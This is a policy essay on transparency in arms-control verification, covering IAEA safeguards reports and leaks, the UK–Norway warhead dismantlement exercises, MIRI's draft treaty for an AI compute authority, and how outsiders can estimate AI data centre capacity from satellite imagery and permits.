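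By 2010 the report gave a single figure for whether inspectors had met their objectives. In the largest group of states, they had met them at only 23 of the 31 fuel and conversion plants evaluated. The report for 2015 gave no such results. Heinonen attributes some of the change to a new approach that relies less on fixed criteria for each plant, but points out that the agency still sets minimum goals under it.

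The need to keep secrets from the public can't easily explain this, because the report already went only to governments. Officials may have feared leaks or thought the old figures misleading under the new system. Whatever the reason, the governments that direct the agency lost a simple way to see whether its inspections were getting better or worse.

The missing data also matters for the dispute over plutonium accounting, because the IAEA's defence relies partly on its cameras and seals. Henry Sokolski, who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, recalled seeing an unpublished report on how often the cameras in one country were not working. He told McIntosh and Burr that "a bit more candor" would help, in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*. Anna Weichselbraun, an anthropologist who had been an intern in the safeguards department,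 thought the agency was very afraid of criticism, but that its secrecy also hid good work.

The IAEA's secretariat shares the blame with its governing council, which decides whether to release the Safeguards Implementation Report and includes states that the report might embarrass. Laura Rockwood, the former IAEA lawyer who became a VERTIC trustee, said in 2015 that the secretariat had repeatedly proposed releasing the report.

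There is also a reasonable case for delaying some figures or combining small categories, but not for withholding the overall results indefinitely. Only four reprocessing plants were under safeguards in 2000, and inspectors missed their goal at one. An expert who saw that figure might guess which plant it was, and a government that wanted to cheat would learn where the inspectors were weak.

### What happened when the report leaked

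In June 2013 someone gave reporters the Safeguards Implementation Report for 2012 within about a day of the start of the council's meeting. Goldschmidt used it in *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2013) to show which governments were neglecting their duties. More than 180 of Brazil's accounting reports had arrived over 40 days late, as had 81% of Thailand's. Several states had delayed inspectors, limited their work or refused to let them take environmental samples. Goldschmidt thought this far more worrying than late paperwork, but the IAEA report did not name the states that had done it without good reason.

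The public discussion was less careful. The report stated that 71 states had not answered the agency's questions on time, and Twitter users claimed this meant nearly half of all nations were defying inspectors. Others complained of bias because the agency had spent 1,356 days inspecting in Iran and only 180 in France. France has nuclear weapons, so the NPT does not require it to accept full safeguards.

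In *Safeguards in the Spotlight*, Hibbs (2013) corrected the story within days. Nearly all the states that were often late were developing countries with very little nuclear activity, and he saw no sign that they were cheating. He admitted that his remark to Reuters had been "very misleading". Officials therefore have reason to fear that the public will misread technical reports. But Hibbs could correct the mistakes because he had read the report, and the agency could have prevented many of them by publishing it with an explanation.

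### The reports on Iran

The IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran provide a longer test, because they have been leaking for about two decades. In June 2020 Russia's envoy complained that Western news agencies had obtained one of the reports within minutes of its distribution, according to TASS's *Iranian report leak reveals lack of confidentiality in IAEA*. That December, Press TV (2020) quoted Iran's ambassador as saying that a report based on a confidential Iranian letter had reached the media before the council's members could find it. Iran Watch, a website run by an American research group, posts full texts, including an IAEA report of November 2025 marked "For official use only". The council also releases many of the reports, and the agency has put at least one from 2025 on its own site (IAEA, 2025).

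Iran says the council needs its consent to do this. The wording of paragraph 5 gives Iran a reasonable argument, at least for the detailed figures on nuclear material. Iran can also fairly complain that the public can read far more about its nuclear plants than about most other countries'.

The harm from disclosure is harder to establish. As early as 2005, Iran warned the IAEA that disclosure could help someone attack its nuclear sites, and in 2025 Israel and the United States attacked them. But both countries are IAEA members. According to Iran's own letter, more than 1,000 people from across the membership can open the reports on a restricted website, so neither government needed a leak to read them. In the letter, Iran asserts that disclosure damages its industry and security, but gives no example of a published report that led to an attack or a commercial loss.

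Leaks might also have made Iran less willing to cooperate. It cut back inspections later in the month of the letter, but it did so under a law that demanded sanctions relief. The leaks probably both irritated Iran and gave it a convenient excuse to cooperate less.

On the evidence here, publishing these reports has done more demonstrable good than harm. Outsiders know from them that inspectors have lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. The June 2026 report also gave the Institute for Science and International Security grounds to criticise the agency, and let other readers check the criticism. That doesn't mean it would be safe to publish inspection plans or plant designs, which the reports mostly leave out.

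### Releasing some of it, or releasing it later

Delay works well for information that becomes less sensitive with time, but a rule on delayed release is of little use if nobody has the job of applying it. In 1996 the IAEA's council decided to release most of its documents after two years, though the secretariat's proposal had excluded the Safeguards Implementation Report. The council never published the decision. McIntosh and Burr found in 2015 that the IAEA had released very few of the documents since, and that even records more than 30 years old remained closed in Vienna. Researchers could read the record of a 1969 council meeting in the US National Archives but not at the IAEA.

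Agencies can release some information sooner by redacting it. The restricted report for 2000 analysed each missed inspection goal without naming the plant or the country, and a similar version might have been suitable for the public. However, readers may still work out the missing name, as with the reprocessing plants.

An agency can also let a vetted outsider see its secrets and publish only a conclusion. The IAEA and the OPCW have external auditors, usually from a member state's national audit office, who examine their finances and management but don't recheck plutonium balances or chemical analyses. Scientists with security clearance could recheck those, but the public would have to trust both the scientists and whoever chose them.

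Sensitive information can sometimes stay with its owner. A state may ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive plant designs on the state's premises instead of taking copies. Under a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) procedure, companies can ask not to send such information to the IAEA. In a related technique called managed access, the host lets inspectors into a sensitive building but covers equipment, limits their route and controls what they carry. The most detailed public trials of managed access took place in Norway and Britain.

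### The UK–Norway exercises

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study whether inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, could verify that a nuclear-armed state, such as Britain, had dismantled a weapon, without the inspectors learning how to build one. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the first two exercises, held in Norway in December 2008 and June 2009.

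To avoid passing on real secrets, Britain and Norway swapped roles. Norwegians played Torland, a nuclear-armed state that had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs, and Britons played inspectors from Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons. The inspectors followed one mock bomb, which contained radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium. In 2008 they toured the site and negotiated what they could do there, and in 2009 they monitored the dismantling.

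The inspectors never saw inside the bomb and were not in the room when technicians took it apart. A few of them saw its outer casing, but otherwise they saw only closed containers. The hosts gave them a partial history with serial numbers and some measurements. The inspectors had to give up phones and watches, use numbered notepads that the hosts checked, and stay with escorts.

They relied instead on controlling what went in and out. Before work began, they swept the room with gamma and neutron detectors to make sure it held no radioactive material, then sealed it. The bomb was brought in inside its container, and the inspectors checked everything else that entered or left. Afterwards, one container was supposed to hold the radioactive core and the others nothing radioactive. If the readings matched this and no radioactive material remained in the room, the core had to be in the declared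 container.

The hosts supplied the seals, so the inspectors added glitter in glue to stop anyone swapping them. The glitter set in a random pattern, which the inspectors photographed and later checked for changes by flicking between two images. This worked, but it was slow. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly.

The inspectors checked the declared container with an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed answer. A germanium detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays, which differ between radioactive materials. An electronic unit compared them with those of the declared material, showed a green light if enough of it was there or a red light if not, and then deleted the data. British and Norwegian laboratories designed the device together and each built a prototype.

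The light was green all four times. The inspectors reported high confidence that the objects the hosts had declared as the Odin bomb and its containers had gone through the whole process. But they could not confirm that the declared bomb was an Odin, or even a bomb at all. The barrier showed only that the right material was present, so a dishonest host could have put that material in a dummy. The two governments call this the "initialization problem" and did not solve it. The exercise also did not include any deliberate cheating, so it did not seriously test the inspectors' confidence.

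The hosts had too few staff to escort everyone, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. A real nuclear-armed state would presumably bring more guards, which would slow the inspection down.

### A less friendly host

In December 2010 the countries took their real-life roles. British officials and weapons scientists played Torland in a low-security building on one of Britain's nuclear weapons sites, and Norwegians played the inspectors. According to *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative* (2012), the planners told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests rather than anticipate them.

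The hosts refused to provide building plans or explain how the container was made. They allowed four inspectors in at a time, for up to 75 minutes, citing rules on explosives and radiation. They also kept visits short because short visits were easier to control. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes applied to the room with the container, while the hosts included the time spent changing into protective clothing. The inspectors completed their tasks but could not work out how someone might smuggle material out, and they had little confidence in the results.

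The contrast with 2009 makes it harder to rely on inspectors' confidence. Inspectors had less access in 2010, which is a good reason to be less sure. But the 2009 team had also cited the hosts' "exemplary" cooperation as a reason for its high confidence, and hosts can be polite while cheating. An American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also found that confidence between hosts and inspectors was easy to disrupt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

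VERTIC, which had helped to start the collaboration, sat with the joint planning team as an independent observer. Andreas Persbo of VERTIC presented observations alongside the two countries' scientists at an NPT meeting in May 2009, according to the agenda in Reistad, Burjan and colleagues' *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2009). The British defence ministry and the Norwegian foreign ministry funded the collaboration, according to Hoibraten (2011), so VERTIC was not fully independent of the two governments. Still, an outsider saw how the two sides planned the tests, which was safe because the bomb was fake. The official account of the 2010 exercise, which took place on a real weapons site, mentions only British and Norwegian planners.

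### Who checks the device?

An information barrier shifts the problem of trust from the weapon to the device used to check it. The host worries that the device might secretly record the weapon's design, while the inspectors worry that it might show a green light whatever is in the container. The UK government therefore says that both sides must approve any equipment as meeting an agreed specification and unable to collect sensitive information.

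This is hard to arrange because the host won't allow foreign electronics near a warhead, or let them leave afterwards. In practice the host supplies the device, and the inspectors need a way to tell whether it is honest. The usual proposal is for the host to supply several copies, from which the inspectors choose some to take apart and another to use. Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors dismantle three and use a fourth. If the host has rigged two, the chance that all three dismantled copies are clean and the fourth is rigged is:

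*8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 2/7 ≈ 0.13*

Rigging any other number of copies would not improve the host's chances. The host would succeed 13% of the time, and the inspectors would catch it 53% of the time. These odds would deter most governments, but they hold only if an inspector who takes a rigged copy apart notices the change. Even a good laboratory might miss a change inside a chip, and a flaw in the shared design would be in every copy.

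The inspectors also have to be sure that the host uses the copy they chose. In 2010 the two sides tested random selection with seals. The hosts carried the chosen seals to the container in a clear plastic bag that the inspectors were supposed to watch, but both sides lost sight of it at times. After a measurement, the British-Norwegian design let inspectors check every module except the one that had processed the secret data, which is the one they would most want to see. The detector is another weakness, because it receives the full signal before the barrier removes anything.

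The United States, Russia and the IAEA had met the same obstacle between 1996 and 2002, when they developed a more capable barrier for plutonium from weapons. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) write in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the project lost political momentum before questions about authenticating the equipment were resolved. A United Nations group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament should begin work in 2027.

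If governments published the full design of a barrier, outside scientists could build one, test it on ordinary radioactive sources and look for ways to fool it. Cryptographic methods could also show later whether someone had altered a record. But only the people in the room could tell whether the barrier used on the warhead matched the published design.

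## What role do proposals for an AI compute authority give to outsiders?

No AI compute authority exists yet, but researchers and campaigners have proposed a growing number of AI safety agreements since 2023 (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet want such an agreement and offer it as a goal to work towards. The agreement would create a powerful inspectorate but give people outside government almost no way to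 check it.

### What the inspectors would control

The inspectorate, called the Coalition Technical Body, would begin with chips, which are easier to count than software. Any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, member states would give the Technical Body a register of these chips and their locations, which they would update every 90 days. They would need permission to move chips and supervision to destroy them, even broken ones.

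The draft measures AI training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers could train freely up to 10²² FLOP, would need approval between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not go higher. The ceiling is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much. The chip and training limits are meant to work together. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, so the time they need to reach the first threshold is:

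*10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week*

Breaking the ban with a cluster small enough to stay undeclared would be slow, because reaching the ceiling would take two years.

A developer who wanted approval would hand over the training code and give the Technical Body's staff supervised access to the data, which might include medical records, bank details, trade secrets and classified material. The developer would then wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, either of whom could refuse. The Technical Body could pause a training run that looked dangerous. It would also decide which AI research to monitor and which to prohibit, a power over scientists that neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has.

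### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would direct the Technical Body. The two governments would appoint its director-general, fund its regular budget and amend the agreement. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the Technical Body's decisions. Other countries might join later, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the council would "initially and perhaps ultimately" consist of these two.

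Under Article X, the Technical Body would give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered. At UNSCOM, American intelligence secretly took more from the inspections than the inspectors knew. The two governments would have less reason to steal the Technical Body's data, because they would already be entitled to it. But a company in India or France would have to accept that both governments could see whatever the inspectors learned about its chips.

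Other member governments would get much less. The council could invite some of them to its discussions and would invite all of them to a review conference every three years. They could suggest amendments, which the council could ignore. Any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but the United States and China would both have to approve it, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. At the OPCW, blocking a challenge inspection takes three quarters of the organisation's own council.

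### What the public would get

None of the fifteen articles mentions NGOs or journalists, or gives anyone outside government the right to observe meetings or see documents. The council could still let NGOs into its review conferences through rules of procedure, as the OPCW does for its conferences. But it would not have to, and a meeting every three years would be a poor way to follow an inspectorate's daily work.

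Researchers could take part in one modest way, by asking the Technical Body whether a project counted as restricted research and requesting a change to the definition.

Under Article XIII, which covers the Technical Body's tests of new AI models, the director-general could release detailed information to the public if this "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction". A warning about a dangerous model would probably qualify, but a list of missed inspections probably would not. The United States or China could presumably also veto a release. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA's confidentiality rule hasn't stopped it from publishing detailed reports. However, the IAEA does not publish its main report on how well its inspectors performed.

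Article XII allows members, as a last resort, to use cyberattacks or military force to stop someone from building superintelligence. This is the only situation in which the draft clearly requires publication. The attacking government would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, but not its evidence. The council would then review whether the attack was justified. It acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The commentary cites UNSCOM and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents but does not mention that UNSCOM was used for spying.

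### Whistleblowers

The draft does much more for whistleblowers. Members would have to prevent employers and officials from dismissing, threatening or prosecuting them. Contracts that forbade them to speak would be void, and members would offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues point out that IAEA safeguards do not protect informants from retaliation by their own governments, which was also a weakness of Rotblat's plan for citizen inspectors.

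But the protection covers people who report violations of the agreement or other activities that seriously risk human extinction. The examples, such as hidden chips and false declarations, are mostly things states or companies would do. Some misconduct by inspectors would also count. If an inspector took a bribe to ignore hidden chips, a colleague could report the chips. The draft also makes it a violation to reveal a whistleblower's identity without authorisation. But an inspector who complained that managers had deleted an inconvenient finding might have no protection.

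Whistleblowers would also have to go to the coalition or a member government. Brendan Whelan, the OPCW inspector who took his complaint about Douma to a panel of outsiders, would not have been protected. Governments would have trouble complaining about the Technical Body too, because the dispute procedure is written for complaints against other member states.

Two of the rules also seem to conflict. If a Chinese engineer told the Technical Body about hidden chips in China, the body would have to protect the engineer's identity but also give the Chinese government all the information it receives. The draft doesn't specify which rule takes priority. Removing the engineer's name might not protect them if only a few people knew about the chips.

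### A more open version

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes similar limits on AI under a different kind of agency. It was published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The agency would be modelled on the OPCW, with a conference of all members and a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the conference would elect the other ten.

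| | US–China agreement | Treaty with a 15-seat council |
|---|---|---|
| When all members meet | Every three years | At least once a year |
| Who sees data on declared training runs | The Technical Body, the United States and China | The agency; all members get the evidence if it finds a violation |
| Who approves a challenge inspection | The United States and China together | A majority of the council |
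| Where whistleblowers can go | The coalition or a member government | The agency or a member government |

The articles that set up this agency and its inspections give NGOs no role either, but members could admit them to its yearly conference. The rule on evidence is probably more important, because it would let every member government examine the case if the agency accused a country of an illegal training run. Some governments would probably ask their own academics for help.

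The notes to this treaty acknowledge that governments might not trust a central agency, or might fear that its most powerful members would control it. As an alternative, the notes suggest a narrow deal between the United States and China, which is close to what the MIRI agreement became.

Other proposals also concentrate on how governments would check one another. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a report led by the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) outline six layers of verification, from security features in chips to national intelligence. One layer is whistleblowing, which they describe as "non-public". They treat satellite images and open-source information as weaker supplements. They warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest safeguards that include limiting what inspectors can learn and requiring several parties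 to approve any enforcement. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but they would not help an outsider find out that inspectors had missed something.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests separate bodies for political decisions, scientific advice, monitoring and disputes. The scientific body could be useful if its members were independent and could question the monitoring body's methods.

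### Why keep it closed?

Speed is one reason for the closed design. Under the MIRI draft, a member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to respond. The director-general could immediately change the limits on training for up to 30 days. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve each change. This is a good argument for a small council, but it doesn't justify keeping observers out, because they don't vote. Publishing the results of an inspection a year later wouldn't slow the inspection either.

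Security is a better reason for secrecy. The Technical Body would handle training code and copies of unfinished AI models. Someone who copied a model would already have most or all of what makes it dangerous, whereas someone who stole a warhead design would still need plutonium. Even detailed test results might help someone build a more capable system, and the locations of chips could help an attacker choose targets. But publishing the number of planned inspections that the Technical Body failed to carry out would rarely create a security risk.

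The proposal also had to be one that the two leading AI powers might accept. It says that decision-making power should reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities". The draft gives even foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, so neither government is likely to welcome visits from NGOs.

The two governments would also watch each other. Each would have a large intelligence service, all the Technical Body's data and a strong motive to catch the other cheating. No NGO could match that, so one could argue that this agreement would need outside watchdogs less than the IAEA does.

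That works as long as the two governments' interests conflict. Both might prefer to leave military data centres alone, or to restrict research more strictly in other countries than at home, and nobody else would have the data to show it. If the two governments disagreed, other countries might hear only an accusation and a denial, as they did about the alleged Chinese nuclear test in 2020. Seismologists could at least examine some recordings of that event. In a dispute over a secret training run, the evidence might be in files that only the two governments and the Technical Body could see, and one of the governments might be preparing an attack.

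The closed arrangements could also last a long time. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*. Scher and colleagues think the halt they propose might last for decades. Secrecy meant for the early years can easily outlast them, as it did at the OPCW.

Secrecy would also make it difficult to end the halt. Scher and colleagues present their draft as a way to carry out a 2025 public statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it was safe. Scientists could hardly reach a meaningful consensus if most of the relevant results were secret.

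### Research that tests the inspectors

Article VIII restricts research that would "undermine verification", including work on AI training methods designed to evade the limits. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the Technical Body had prohibited. This is understandable, because a paper on how to hide a training run would help anyone trying to cheat.

The same paper might be the best evidence that the inspectors' methods don't work. A calculation like Marvin Miller's for plutonium might be allowed, since it would only estimate the chance of detecting a violation. A working demonstration that fooled the inspectors' equipment would be more convincing, but also more likely to count as restricted research. The Technical Body would decide what to restrict, so it could suppress evidence of its own weaknesses, even if it meant to protect the agreement.

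Researchers in neighbouring fields might also have to give interviews to American and Chinese officials, who could monitor where they worked. The Technical Body would therefore supervise the people best qualified to criticise it.

Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was created, even if a private citizen worked it out. They acknowledge that its constitutionality is unsettled. The US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

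### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is pursuing a broader set of principles. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the prime minister wanted to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. The resulting proposal, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

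"Independent" here probably means independent of the companies that build AI. Such checks could help outside watchdogs indirectly, by training people who don't work for the companies and might later scrutinise an AI compute authority. But checking an AI model is different from checking an international inspectorate. Much would depend on who chose the checkers and whether they could publish what they found.

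Those details may be hard to agree on. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, so it is unlikely to show first in its own law how independent checks could work.

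### Which clauses would have to change?

The MIRI draft could let outsiders take part without giving them model files or a vote. The table lists one suggested change to each main clause.

| Article | Present rule | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| III, on the governing bodies | No regular meeting of all members | Hold a yearly conference with accredited observers, and make any government that excludes one give its name and reasons |
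| VIII, on research | Restricts work that undermines verification | Exempt good-faith tests of the inspectors' methods, with a private warning first and publication after a fixed delay |
| X, on whistleblowers | Covers violations reported to the coalition or a member | Cover misconduct by the Technical Body, let an independent panel receive reports, and withhold informants' identities from both council members |
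| XIII, on publication | The director-general may release test details to reduce extinction risk | Require yearly figures on planned, completed and refused inspections |
| XIV, on reviews | Invites member governments every three years | Invite observers too, and publish an outside assessment of the Technical Body beforehand |

The change to Article VIII matters most for technical scrutiny, because observers and yearly figures would be of limited use if nobody could publish a test of the methods. Delaying publication would give the inspectors time to fix a weakness before cheats learned of it. If a weakness had no quick fix, the Technical Body could reasonably ask for a longer delay. An independent panel should probably decide whether to grant it, since the inspectors would have an interest in keeping the flaw secret.

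Some of these changes would not require a formal amendment. The Technical Body could write the exemption into its definition of restricted research, and it could publish inspection totals, which no article forbids. But under this draft, the United States or China alone could veto either step, and formal amendments would need the consent of both. At the OPCW, by comparison, it took two objecting governments to block even mild changes to how NGOs are admitted.

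## What could outsiders learn about AI data centres from public evidence?

The MIRI draft gives the public no right to see the Technical Body's register of AI chips, but the largest data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes estimates for 99 of them, compiled without access to any inspectorate's files. Their computing equipment can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW). Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

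### From a cleared field to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts often start with leads from news stories, company announcements and social media. In one case they had read only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there as Amazon's because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

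A data centre can look much like a warehouse from above, so analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Cooling equipment reveals the most, because almost all the power that racks of chips use turns into heat, which has to leave the building. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre.

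Analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans, and estimate how much heat the units can remove from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry assumes three gallons a minute for each "ton" of cooling, and 4,396 watts per ton:

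*144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW*

The last step is to convert power into a number of chips. Analysts seldom know which chips a company has installed, so they usually infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing capacity.

Permits and grid records are a second source of evidence. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application often includes blueprints. The generators' total capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak demand, but many of the largest AI sites now have much less backup power than they use. Grid records can mislead too. Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, gets its power from gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, where Cleanview, a market-data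 firm, counted about 59 in satellite images in May 2026.

Company statements need the most checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed the construction of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it had also moved its target date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

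Outsiders can use a less laborious method for sites that nobody has studied closely. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers 403 large American data centres and uses a statistical model to estimate missing power capacities from floor area, climate and other features. Floor area may be a poor guide to an AI site, though, because its racks use much more power than ordinary ones.

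### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch AI's data centre database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at launch, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that coverage had reached 44% across 86 sites by September 2026. The estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total exactly. Most of the sites are in the United States, so the list is probably least complete in countries where governments publish least.

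Based on product specifications, a single site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch's model predicts. The errors have been smaller in practice. Epoch's estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the real cooling capacity, and in the others they were 77% to 118% of some other reference figure. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But it adjusted the model to fit the same reference data, so the errors at new sites could well be larger.

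Misidentifying equipment causes worse mistakes. Epoch's analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Colossus 2 is a good case for testing satellite evidence against company figures. In January 2026 Musk announced that it was the first gigawatt-scale AI cluster, as Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported. Soon after, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* cited satellite images that showed only 350 MW of cooling. A later SpaceX filing for investors, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* compares with the images, describes a first cluster of about 110,000 chips and 210 MW. Epoch thinks this was all that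 was running in January. If so, the satellite images gave a much more accurate picture of the site's capacity than Musk's announcement did.

By June 2026 the figures in the filing implied about 946 MW for all the computing equipment, while the visible cooling suggested about 850 MW, or 10% less. The two estimates are close, but this was not a blind test because Epoch had the filing and used it for its main estimate. Epoch's forecasts have been less accurate. In November 2025 it expected the whole site, including cooling, to pass 1 GW in February 2026, but its later figures put this between April and June.

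### How small a cluster matters?

To see which sites could quickly break the MIRI draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, suppose that each H100 needs 1.5 kW, including its share of the overhead. At the chip's usual 16-bit precision it can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A 100 MW site then holds about 67,000 chips, and the time it needs is:

*10²⁴ ÷ (67,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 38,000 seconds, or about 10.5 hours*

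The table repeats the calculation for smaller clusters. The last column combines the draft's assessment with the one in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory.

| H100s | Power | Time to reach the ban | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67,000 | 100 MW | 10.5 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 3 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 1 month | Sometimes, but not reliably |
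| 100 | 150 kW | 10 months | No |
| 16 | 24 kW | 5 years | No |

Scher and colleagues estimate two years instead of five for 16 H100s, the draft's limit for unmonitored hardware, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast.

The figure of 1.5 kW is reasonable for H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, on Musk's earlier Memphis site, gives 139 MW for its first 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.4 kW each before cooling. Power per H100-equivalent varies a lot with other chips. Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kW, whereas Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, on a Chinese site with Huawei's own chips, implies 2.1 kW. A 100 MW site could therefore have the capacity of 48,000 to 118,000 H100s, and would reach the ban's threshold in 6 to 15 hours. An inspectorate would want to know about a site at either end of that range.

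Outsiders can therefore check sites large enough to be used to break the ban within hours, but they can't check small clusters. Satellites may miss a cluster of around 1,000 chips, which could still be used to break the ban in a month. Newer chips make the problem worse, since a single rack of 72 Nvidia B200s has the capacity of about 180 H100s and, on the same assumptions, could be used to break the ban in a little over five months. An electricity company might notice the rack because it draws about as much power as 100 American homes, but a satellite wouldn't detect it.

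The problem would grow if AI research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds each year, so the authority would have to keep lowering its limits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limits fell, the search for hidden computers would be the first part of such an agreement to fail. They think tracking new chips from the factory would remain more effective. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run across many small sites.

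Even at a large site, a run of 10.5 hours would end before an analyst had bought a satellite image, so outsiders have to find the site while it is being built. They usually can, because the gigawatt sites in Epoch's first list took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach that size. But Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux building and reached about 100,000 H100-equivalents little more than four months after work started. Analysts who looked only for newly cleared land could have missed it.

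### Checking the authority's register

After each 90-day update of the register, the Technical Body could publish a shorter version with the names of large sites, their approximate sizes and a total for each country. Outsiders could compare this with their own lists and ask the authority to explain each difference.

| Gap | Possible innocent reason | What the authority could be asked |
|---|---|---|
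| A site is on the outside list only | It isn't finished, or does no AI work | Did inspectors visit, and what did they find? |
| A site is on the register only | Outsiders missed it | Usually nothing |
| The sizes differ widely | Outsiders misread the cooling, or some halls are empty | Did inspectors count the chips themselves? |

Suppose outsiders estimate a site's capacity at 67,000 H100-equivalents. If that could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, the range is about 48,000 to 94,000. A declared figure of 60,000 would be consistent with the estimate, but 20,000 would not. Even if every declaration is honest, one in five should fall outside its estimated range, or about 20 of Epoch's 99 sites. A declaration outside the range is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, and publishing it as an accusation would be unfair.

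Outsiders can use national totals to find signs of an under-declaration, but not to rule one out. If they found sites with three million H100-equivalents in a country that had declared two million, the declaration would probably be too low. If they found only one million, they would learn little, because they might have missed half the sites. Adding up many sites also won't cancel out an error common to all of them, such as assuming the wrong chip type for a whole country. The faulty scale in a plutonium plant creates the same problem.

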